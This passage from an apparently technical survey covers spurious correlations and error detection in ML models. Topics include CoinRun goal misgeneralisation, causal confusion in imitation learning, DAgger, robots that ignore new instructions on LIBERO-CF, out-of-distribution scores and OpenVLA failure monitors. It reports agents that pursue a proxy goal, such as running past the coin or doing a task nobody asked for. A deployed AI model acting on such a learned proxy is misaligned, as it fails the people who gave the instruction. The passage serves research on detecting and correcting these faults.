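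*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied with a different measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argued that some of them may detect unknown signals after all. A later test on sound recordings was also favourable. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to the training recordings of a network that recognises emotions. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUROC of 0.92, and the paper concludes that they would expose such a problem even if nobody knew about it. But the test recordings contained the coughs, and no participants had to decide whether the highlighted sound indicated a fault. A network trained on recordings without the added coughs also gave some importance to an added cough.

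The difficulty seems to remain in more recent work. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting misleading correlations a significant challenge and notes that sparse autoencoders often fail on out-of-distribution data. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that heatmaps fail because they show where a model looks but not what it sees there. When the highlighted regions of two classes looked alike, heatmaps didn't help people, however faithful they were to the model. The SHAP rankings had the same limitation, since they showed that distance mattered but not that the network used it wrongly.

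Explanations can also make people trust a model more without helping them judge it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews several studies in which even incorrect explanations raised trust, and others in which nonsensical explanations lowered it. Incorrect explanations have also made people, especially non-experts, less accurate in classification tasks.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent experiments, compared eight versions of Shapley values, including independent and conditional ones. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews. They judged whether each case was risky, with or without an explanation of the model's score, and said how confident they were. No version improved their decisions, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Participants weren't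 asked to find a planted fault, so the experiment doesn't show which version would be best for that. The usual automatic measures of an explanation's quality, such as how well it identifies the inputs the model depends on, were also poor predictors of whether people found it clear.

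## Game agents and robots whose signals disagree

A game agent or robot acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next, whereas a classifier judges one input at a time. The agent's or robot's training may also contain signals that always agree, such as a goal and the place where it always appears. Researchers have closely studied one such case in CoinRun, a simple video game.

### Attributing the value of a CoinRun screen

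In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies, buzzsaws and pits to reach a coin at the right end. A program generates each level's layout at random. In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network to play the game by reinforcement learning, with the coin as the only reward. For each picture of the game, the network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value, which estimates the chance of completing the level. The trained network failed about one level in 200.

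The team wanted to know which objects on the screen raised or lowered the value. Let a be the activations of one hidden layer, and F(a) the value that the rest of the network computes from them. The attribution to activation a_i is a_i times the average slope of F with respect to a_i along the straight line from 0 to a. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0). For example, if F(a) = a1·a2 and a = (2, 3), each attribution is 3, and they add up to the output of 6. Using only the slope at (2, 3) would make each attribution 6, for a total of 12.

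The layer has 32 channels at many positions on the screen, which is too many numbers to read directly, so the team used non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few patterns. Several of the patterns each corresponded to one kind of object, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. The team overlaid each pattern on the game in its own colour.

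These overlays usually made it possible to explain a failure step by step. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so it steered as if the buzzsaw did not exist, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late to avoid.

They also looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value had predicted. In one, the value rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the crouching character resembled a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to change what the agent did.

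To check the explanations, the team edited the network to remove the direction v that corresponds to buzzsaws from the activations a, replacing a with a − v·(v·a)/‖v‖² before the next layer. Buzzsaws then ended 12.76 per cent of 10,000 levels, up from 0.37 per cent, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. When the team instead made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, buzzsaws ended 32.20 per cent of levels, so the edited network must still have detected some of them in another way.

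The overlays gave coins a positive attribution, as one would hope. But every level ended with both a coin and a long wall, so training did not determine how much credit each should get, just as it did not for the valve's two sensors.

### Moving the coin

A year later, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, separated the two signals by putting the coin at a random place in each level. An agent trained on ordinary levels still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The network the 2020 team had published did the same. The input is inconsistent because the agent was familiar with both the coin and the end of the level but had never seen them apart.

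An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens, using 50,000 levels with moved coins. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a program that only moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent survives better, which could explain the difference. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) found that its agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would, so the coin may have had a small influence.

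When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the attribution analysis on the new levels, the coin generally no longer received positive value. A member of the 2020 team cautioned in a comment that these levels came from a slightly different version of the game. jbkjr and Langosco had also picked the feature directions on the changed levels, so they could have missed a weaker coin direction. Langosco and colleagues made a more direct comparison using 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the value at any stage of a level, but the value was much higher near the end.

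They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. Yet the value was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually stood in training. The policy had learned "move right", while the value depended on the wall, and neither had learned "get the coin". Even a faithful attribution of the value can therefore explain the agent's actions poorly.

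This agent learned from reward, so the fault is not limited to imitation learning. Its training included failures, because hitting an enemy ended the level without a reward. But it could never reach the end of a training level without also reaching the coin, so it never lost reward by preferring the end to the coin.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent miss it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of the level learned to find them anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the goal over a large area before the agent stopped relying on the goal's usual corner.

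Armstrong and colleagues gave their algorithm pictures of the new levels without any rewards. It constructed two candidate reward functions that agreed on the training levels but not on the new ones, and a person chose between them. After further training with the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The method can expose the ambiguity but needs outside input to resolve it, as does Teney and colleagues' method of training several image models. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard to check.

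In some tests, the designers may not have decided which answer is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is an error only if the agent was meant to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward fits both goals.

### The brake light

Robots often learn by *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. If the demonstrations are all successful, every training example is positive.

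*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, although braking causes the light. The same network trained with the dashboard hidden has to learn from the road and drives better.

Suppose the demonstrations consist of 1,000 video frames with ten stops, each 20 frames long, and the light follows the brake pedal with a delay of one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it predicts 98 per cent of the driver's actions correctly. On the road, it never brakes, because the light cannot come on until the car has braked. In the demonstrations, the light is off with a pedestrian ahead for only one frame per stop, but when this policy drives,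 that situation continues until the car hits somebody.

De Haan and colleagues produced the same fault in simple control problems and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, they printed it on the screen as a small number. The network trained with the number predicted the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations better than the one trained without it, but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment in which a policy with access to the car's past positions did better on held-out data than a policy without it. The first policy averaged 6.49 collisions and the second 3.38, though both figures varied widely. As with the benefits networks, anyone choosing between these policies by held-out score would have picked the worse one.

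Their remedy is to train one network on random subsets of its inputs, along with a list of the inputs in each subset. With three inputs, this gives eight possible policies. The researchers then run some of these policies and use the total reward of each run to estimate which inputs help. On two control problems, this identified the right inputs after tens of runs. Alternatively, they can ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most, which finds informative test inputs automatically. With images, they first needed another network to separate the picture into distinct factors, such as the position of the ball.

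### How mistakes compound

A cloned policy's mistakes can also lead it into situations that the expert never encountered. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than the expert the policy can perform. If the policy chooses a different action from the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's own observations, and each of T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, then the policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε on average.

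With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100. If mistakes did not compound, there would be 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake on average. Since each step adds at most 1 to the total, a total of 100 means that every step goes wrong.

A policy can be that bad with an error rate of only 1 per cent. Suppose it always errs on the first of 100 steps but agrees with the expert on the other 99. If the first mistake takes it off the road for good, it loses all 100 steps. If it instead has a 1 per cent chance of erring at each step and never recovers, it loses about 37 steps on average.

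Errors can compound even faster in robotic control. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error can grow like 2^H over H steps. Many robots predict a "chunk" of k actions at once, and if the policy fits whole chunks well, the growth falls to about (k + 1)^(H/k). Over ten steps, chunks of five reduce the growth factor from 1,024 to about 36. The paper finds that acting on an earlier observation gives the same reduction without chunks.

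### Collecting corrections with DAgger

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help with these mistakes. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to copy a person's steering in a kart-racing game, on a track from which the kart could fall. More laps by the same person did not improve the policy, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes.

Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data where the learner actually goes:

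1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat from step 2.

After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's policies got stuck there during data collection and learned to get free.

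DAgger adds positive examples in new situations rather than labelling the old actions as wrong. Its guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error on situations that the learner visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within three steps, u is at most about 3, and uTε is 3 in the example instead of 100. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The method also needs an expert who can say what to do in situations that may be dangerous to create, such as a car heading for a pedestrian.

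*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, for a given number of demonstrations, a cloned policy's shortfall relative to the expert can grow in proportion to T, rather than T² as in the older bound. The result requires a deterministic expert, a learner that can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same policy at every step, and training with the logarithmic loss. Under these conditions, asking the expert for corrections cannot improve the guarantee without further assumptions.

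These results all assume that the task stays the same. A policy that matches a deterministic expert on every familiar observation will never reach an unfamiliar one on its own, but a user can create one by giving it a new instruction.

### LIBERO-CF: a familiar scene with a new instruction

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested this on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The study's three main models succeed in 94 to 97 per cent of trials on the original tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. But the training demonstrations usually cover only a few of the things a robot could do in a scene, so the picture alone often indicates the task.

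The researchers kept LIBERO's scenes and wrote 50 new, feasible instructions for them to make a benchmark called LIBERO-CF ("CF" for counterfactual). Some instructions name an object that had only been part of the background, and others name one that the model did not see during its final training. Each model had 50 trials per instruction. The table shows results first for the task in the instruction and then for the task trained in that scene. For each task, it gives the percentage of trials in which the gripper touched the relevant object and the percentage in which the robot completed the task.

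| Model | Touched instructed object | Completed instructed task | Touched trained object | Completed trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

The low success rates on the new instructions could partly reflect missing skills, since the models had no training on those tasks. The last column is clearer evidence, because it shows that in more than three quarters of the trials, OpenVLA-OFT completed a task nobody had asked for.

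Fang and colleagues then gave the models LIBERO's original scenes with no instruction at all. OpenVLA-OFT still completed the trained task in 69.1 per cent of trials, π0.5 in 51.7 per cent and π0 in 18.5 per cent. In one group of tasks, each picture shows which object to fetch, and removing the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success only from 98.4 to 98.2 per cent. In another group, all tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task, and success fell from 97.9 to 10.0 per cent. The model had learned to use language where the demonstrations required it, but elsewhere it could fit the data from the picture alone.

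The researchers also removed the trained object from scenes where the new instructions were about background objects. Average success on the same instructions across three models rose from 20.0 to 40.0 per cent, and for π0.5 it rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. The models could therefore do many of these tasks but did something else when the trained object was present. The remaining failures may have other causes, such as clumsy grasping.

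A real robot arm showed the same fault. The researchers trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one for each of the other two. When they asked for the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in eight of ten trials. After training on "put the apple on the tray and then put the banana on the tray", the robot often put the banana on the tray too, even when the instruction mentioned only the apple.

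### Amplifying the instruction

Fang and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the trained model unchanged. They compute one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without).

If ω = 1, this is the model's ordinary action. Suppose the trained object is on the left and the requested one is on the right. Without an instruction, the model would move the gripper 10 millimetres to the left, and with the instruction only 4, so the instruction shifts the movement 6 millimetres to the right. With ω = 1.5, the gripper moves 1 millimetre to the left, and with ω = 3 it moves 8 to the right. If the instruction doesn't change the model's action, no value of ω can help. Too large a value makes the movements inaccurate.

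The method, counterfactual action guidance, has two versions. One uses the same model for both actions, and the other, which takes more training, gets a_without from a separate model trained without instructions. The table gives the results on LIBERO-CF, with ω = 1.5 for π0.5 and ω = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

| Model and method | Completed instructed task | Completed trained task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no guidance | 13.2 | 60.9 |
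| π0.5, same model for both actions | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| π0.5, separate model | 21.7 | 36.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no guidance | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, same model for both actions | 0.9 | 76.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, separate model | 2.1 | 41.0 |

The guidance was better at preventing the wrong task than at getting the right one done. With the separate model, π0.5 completed the trained task 24.7 percentage points less often, but the instructed task only 8.5 points more often. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance cannot give the model a skill it lacks.

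Demonstrations of the alternative tasks can supply that skill. On the real robot, the researchers varied the number of demonstrations for four such tasks and ran ten trials of each. Added together, the successes were:

| Demonstrations per alternative task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations of a task helped more than guidance without demonstrations. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the CoinRun result, where a few levels with moved coins made a large difference. Such demonstrations break the link between the scene and the task.

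### Where the instruction loses its influence

"Vision overrides language" may not describe every model. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two shortcuts. A model with a *scene shortcut* goes where the task it was trained on in that scene requires, whatever the instruction. A model with an *instruction shortcut* goes where the named object stood in that object's training demonstrations, whatever the picture shows.

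If someone moves the target but keeps the instruction, both shortcuts lead to the same wrong place, so the researchers also kept the scene and asked for another object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went to the place of the scene's original task. π0, a variant called π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training. These three models did use the instruction, but to select a remembered place rather than to find the object in the picture. Many LIBERO-CF instructions name objects that were never a target in training, so the models may have no remembered place to select for them. That could be why π0.5 so often performed the scene's trained task there.

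Zhang and colleagues examined *attention* in π0.5 to find out whether the model could still locate a moved object. Attention weights determine how much each part of a transformer's input draws on the others. After the researchers moved a wine bottle, attention from its name shifted to the bottle's new position in π0.5 but not in π0. Attention is only a hint about what a model uses, so they followed this analysis with an intervention.

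In π0.5, the instruction can influence the action directly or through the model's internal representation of the image. The researchers blocked each route separately in 200 trials with moved objects and in the original scenes.

| Route blocked | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 |

The route through the image guided the arm to the object's current position, while the direct route pulled it back to the old position. With the direct route blocked, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes. Both routes lead to the same place when the object has not moved, so an ordinary test cannot detect the conflict. In π0, the arm never reached the moved object when either route was blocked, so the same visible failure had a different cause.

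The finding also explains a weakness of guidance that amplifies the whole instruction, because such guidance can strengthen both routes. When a can of soup and the butter swapped places, π0.5 reached the soup in 21 of 50 trials without guidance and 5 of 50 with it. Most of the time, the gripper closed on the butter in the soup's old place.

Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the two routes separately. π0.5 starts from random noise and turns it into an action in small steps, each along a predicted velocity v. Let v_g be the change in v that comes from allowing the image to draw on the names in the instruction, and v_d the change that comes from the direct route. They replace v with

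v + 5·v_g − v_d,

which strengthens the first effect and removes the second. In one group of tests with moved objects, this raised π0.5's success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, while guidance with the whole instruction left it at 16.4. On the original LIBERO tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 96.7 per cent of trials without guidance, 95.2 per cent with the separate adjustment and 87.7 per cent with the older method. Fang and colleagues had reported that their guidance preserved performance on trained tasks, but they based this on a few real-robot trials with a separately trained model.

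On the three parts of LIBERO-CF that Zhang and colleagues tested, the two methods' results were much closer, at 18.2 per cent for theirs and 17.9 per cent for the older one. Their method also did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right object. The method can only strengthen a model's existing ability to find an object by name.

### Instructions that the robot cannot carry out

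All the LIBERO-CF instructions are feasible, so the robot should follow them. If an instruction asks for a cup and there is no cup, the robot should stop, say that the cup is missing, or ask what to do, rather than try to follow the instruction or do the task it was trained on.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, replaced the objects in LIBERO instructions with others that appear in none of its scenes, then compared the movements predicted by π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7, with the original demonstrations. Both models reacted less strongly to this change than to an empty instruction, and especially than to directions such as "left" in place of "right". The researchers used recorded scenes and did not test for refusal, but a robot that stopped would have departed sharply from the demonstrated movements.

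Ordinary demonstrations contain few refusals because people record tasks that the robot can do. A policy that outputs only movements also can't indicate that an object is missing, except by staying still. Guidance doesn't solve this, because it increases the influence of any instruction, including an impossible one.

Developers could add training scenes in which the right response is to stop or to give a separate "cannot do this" output. As with the benefits classifier, the choice of examples would matter. If every impossible instruction named an unusual object, the model could learn to reject certain words without checking the scene. It would be more informative to use the same instruction, "pick up the cup", in two scenes that differ only in whether a cup is there. A separate monitor, such as the failure detectors researchers have built for OpenVLA, could also stop the robot without retraining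 its policy.

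## Warning scores for image classifiers and a robot

Researchers designed many warning scores for image classifiers to recognise pictures of classes missing from training. They need to test separately whether such a score also rises when the model is about to make an error.

### Three standard scores

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a *logit*. If f_k(x) is the logit of class k for the image x, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

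p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(x)).

The simplest score is the highest of these probabilities, and a low value is a warning. The *energy* score uses the same logits differently:

E(x) = −log Σ_r exp(f_r(x)).

A high energy score is a warning. Suppose the logits for one image are 5, 1 and 0, and those for another are 15, 11 and 10. The highest probability is 0.976 for both, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energies are −5.02 and −15.02. If the highest logit for familiar images is usually near 15, the energy score will flag the first image, but the softmax score won't.

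The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the activations z(x) in the layer before the logits. It measures how far they lie from the nearest class mean μ_c:

M(x) = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c).

C is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how much each one varies and how they vary together. Dividing by it makes a deviation count more in a direction where familiar images differ little. If two uncorrelated activations have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score if it is in the first activation and 16 if it is in the second.

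### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* tested the highest softmax probability as a way to find a model's mistakes on ordinary test data and to detect inputs from another source. The table gives its AUROC on both tasks.

| Model's task | Own mistakes | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.93 | 0.95 (pictures of scenes) |
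| Handwritten digits | 0.97 | 0.85 (printed letters) |
| Opinions in film reviews | 0.82 | 0.95 (product reviews) |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 0.96 | 0.61 (blogs) |

The score worked well for finding the newspaper model's mistakes but poorly for recognising blogs, and the reverse was true for film reviews. Good performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the other.

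The probabilities can be misleading even when their ranking is useful. On random noise, the digit classifier assigned an average probability of 91 per cent to the digit it predicted.

Li and colleagues explain why scores based on logits conflate the two tasks. These scores measure how uncertain a model is among the classes it knows. That uncertainty can be high for a photograph of several familiar objects, and low for a photograph of a new object that strongly resembles one known class. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the scores separated photographs of new classes from familiar photographs with several possible labels at an AUROC of only about 0.6.

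They also set thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. At those thresholds, the scores based on logits accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images, on average over 14 models. A language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95 per cent of the examples from a second collection. But that collection is for the same task, so many of the accepted answers may have been right, and a monitor for errors should accept right answers.

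### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that many classifiers built from ReLU units become more confident as their input moves away from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input when it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, the same units are active and each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input x by a growing factor α, the scaled input eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, logit k equals α·v_k + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The gap between the largest logit and the others grows linearly with α, so the largest probability approaches 1. This holds in almost every direction, under the mild condition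 that no two logits have the same slopes within a region.

The valve model has a single linear region, so it shows the effect directly. Suppose a logistic function turns its output u into a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−u)) that the valve is open. With the trained weights, the consistent reading (+1, +2) gives u = 1 and a confidence of 0.73 in "open". The contradictory reading (+1, −2) gives u = −0.6 and a confidence of 0.65 in "shut", so a suitable threshold would flag it. But the same contradiction scaled up tenfold, (+10, −20), gives u = −6 and a confidence of 0.998, which is higher than for any training input.

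Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a lower and an upper limit. To address this, they also trained the network on images of noise, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target. For each noise image, the training procedure searched similar images for the one on which the network was most confident.

Another remedy is to add an extra class. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, far from the training data, a suitably designed extra class comes to dominate the original ones. This guarantee doesn't help with unfamiliar inputs close to the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans,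 but not for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### Counting rare combinations of units

An inconsistent input combines familiar signals, so each unit's activation may look normal on its own. Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, therefore looked at pairs of units. From the training data they calculated

rate(n, m) = (number of inputs that activate both n and m) / (number of inputs that activate n).

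The score for a new input is the number of active pairs whose rate is below a limit, such as 5 per cent. Each pair has two rates. If unit n fires on 1,000 images, unit m on 20,000 and both together on 40, then rate(n, m) is 40/1,000, or 4 per cent, and rate(m, n) is 40/20,000, or 0.2 per cent.

Whether this score catches a contradiction depends on how the network represents the signals. Suppose a valve network has one ReLU unit for each sign of each sensor. The units for "sensor 1 positive" and "sensor 2 negative" never fire together in training, so the score flags the contradictory reading (+1, −2). Now suppose the network has only two units, one active when 0.2·s1 + 0.4·s2 is positive and the other when it is negative. The same reading activates only the second unit, as an ordinary reading for a shut valve does, so the score does not flag it.

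The experiments used small pictures of clothing. In one experiment, the researchers left ankle boots out of the training data and then counted rare pairs (below 5 per cent) on 10,000 test pictures.

| Rare pairs per picture | Classified correctly | Classified wrongly | Ankle boots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39,026 | 40,490 | 115,803 |
| Median | 9,380 | 13,811 | 85,318 |
| Maximum | 739,477 | 688,498 | 494,998 |

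The score rose sharply for the new class and only slightly for mistakes on familiar classes. The network correctly classified the picture with the highest count, so a threshold for single pictures would raise false alarms. Myllyaho and colleagues see more promise in monitoring the average count over many inputs, which would rise if a new kind of input became common.

The result also depended on the missing class and the network. With shirts left out, the median was about 16,800 for shirts and 12,700 for correctly classified pictures, probably because shirts share many features with the T-shirts, pullovers and coats in the training data. A much smaller network had at most one rare pair per picture, and only 4.2 per cent of ankle boots produced one.

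An ankle boot is a new kind of object, not a contradiction between familiar signals. The idea behind the score suits contradictory inputs, but these experiments don't show how well it detects them.

### Spectral analysis and current benchmarks

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) describes a method for detecting a classifier's errors rather than new classes. The method treats the classifier's activations at five depths as signals and breaks them down into frequencies, as one might with a sound recording. A second network, trained on data that included labelled mistakes, uses these frequencies and other statistics to predict whether the classifier is wrong.

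The idea was that frequencies change more from layer to layer when the classifier fails. On CIFAR-10, this change averaged 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups. If the values were normally distributed, the change alone would give an AUROC of about 0.54.

In three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the complete detector's results were 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96, an average of 0.79. The second was no better than chance. In the first run, removing the main frequency analysis raised the result from 0.91 to 0.96, which makes it doubtful that frequencies explain the detector's success.

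Arunan reports an AUROC of only 0.505 for the highest softmax probability, compared with 0.93 in the 2016 paper for detecting mistakes on the same collection of photographs. The networks were different but similarly accurate, so we need an explanation for the low baseline before we can trust the detector's apparent advantage. The detector also learned from examples in the same validation set as its test cases, which may have inflated its results.

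"Spectral" can also refer to the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which measure how much the activations vary in different directions. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) describes detectors that flag inputs as unusual when these eigenvalues deviate from the pattern expected for familiar data.

No score is best on every standard benchmark. Li and colleagues found that the simple softmax score remained competitive, and that combining logits with distances helped on only some collections. The Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when they kept only the directions that best separated familiar images from a particular unfamiliar collection. But directions chosen for one collection worked worse on others, and nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs a real monitor will receive.

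Many leading methods now edit a network's activations before computing a score. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports that these methods still perform inconsistently across datasets and models. Guglielmo and Masana's alternative sorts the activations by size and replaces each one with the value of the same rank in a fixed profile from familiar data. They report strong results on different types of network without any settings to tune.

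Unfamiliar images are hard to detect partly because they often resemble a known class inside the network. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) found that these images activate the main features of the class the network predicts, but more weakly than real members of that class do. A score that measures only which features are active would miss this difference.

Detection can look much easier when the detector is trained on known errors. In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) trained a linear classifier on activations and softmax probabilities. Its examples of errors included new classes, corrupted images, images altered by an attacker and ordinary mistakes. It reached an AUROC of 0.973 on CIFAR-10 and 0.941 on ImageNet. But the correct examples were all ordinary images, so a detector could do well on most of the errors just by recognising that an image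 was unusual. Adding corrupted images that the network still classified correctly would show whether the detector was recognising errors or only unusual images.

### Pictures whose cues conflict

The experiments above used new classes, other collections, noise and corrupted images. They didn't use pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, so their results don't show how the scores would behave on such conflicts.

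*A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) tests networks on drawings and other stylised versions of ImageNet's objects. For each class, it records which connections in a network carry unusually strong signals, then measures how much these patterns differ between classes. In one network, the average difference between classes was 0.365 for ordinary photographs and 0.064 for stylised pictures. The measure describes a network's response to a whole collection, so it cannot be used to warn about a single picture. The stylised pictures also don't necessarily have another class's texture.

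Li and colleagues tested the scores on photographs of plain textures, among other images. On striped textures, all the scores based on logits performed close to chance. A classifier can therefore be as confident about a strong texture without its usual object as it is about an ordinary photograph.

For a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, the softmax score should depend on how the classifier weighs shape and texture. If the two have similar influence, the probabilities of "cat" and "elephant" may be close, and the score will give a warning. If texture dominates, the classifier may confidently answer "elephant". The valve models with different weights showed both behaviors.

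A useful test would compare these pictures with others made by the same process, in which a cat's shape has the fur of a different cat. Otherwise, a score could succeed by responding to traces of the editing. To test whether the score detects errors, the researchers would also need to specify whether shape or texture determines the right answer, then compare the scores of right and wrong answers on the conflicting pictures alone.

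### Predicting when OpenVLA will fail

A robot's monitor should warn before the robot fails. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for such a warning in OpenVLA's activations. They ran 20 episodes of each of five simulated LIBERO tasks and changed only the camera image. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57 to 17 per cent.

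They recorded the activations at every step and the time of failure in each failed episode. The time of failure was the first moment when the robot gripped the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress, or the end of the episode if none of these happened. A monitor had to score the moment of failure and the 15 steps before it higher than other steps.

One monitor was a logistic probe, a linear classifier trained on the labelled steps. A second, simpler monitor used the difference between the average activations of failed and successful episodes. The third made small changes to the camera image and measured how much the robot's proposed actions differed. It did not use the activations.

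| Monitor | Image change | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe, layer 16 | Black rectangle | 0.972 | 0.352 |
| Difference of averages, layer 16 | Black rectangle | 0.654 | 0.057 |
| Disagreement between actions | Black rectangle | 0.496 | not given |
| Logistic probe, layer 16 | Camera jitter | 0.689 | 0.062 |
| Difference of averages, layer 16 | Camera jitter | 0.635 | 0.051 |

These figures come from failed episodes only. The researchers fitted both activation monitors on episodes with the rectangle and didn't refit them for camera jitter, which shifted the image. Under jitter, the probe lost most of its advantage over the simpler monitor, which means that much of what it had learned was specific to the rectangle condition. It was still better than chance, which suggests that it didn't respond only to the rectangle.

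A third change, to the image's colours, caused no failures in 100 episodes, so the researchers couldn't calculate an AUROC. The lack of failures is odd, because 43 of the 100 episodes with unaltered images failed.

### Reused starting states

Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on separate runs, but both sets had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so its 0.972 doesn't show that it can predict failures in new episodes. A robot that dropped a pot around step 200 from one starting position might well do the same when the simulator started from that position again. A probe could then score well by recognising the episode and the approximate step, without detecting anything that failures have in common.

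Splitting the recorded steps at random would make the problem worse, since neighbouring steps are nearly identical. Keeping each episode entirely in one set would not solve it if another run recreates almost the same episode. The fitting and test episodes need different starting positions. The camera-jitter test also reused starting positions, so even 0.689 may be too high for new episodes.

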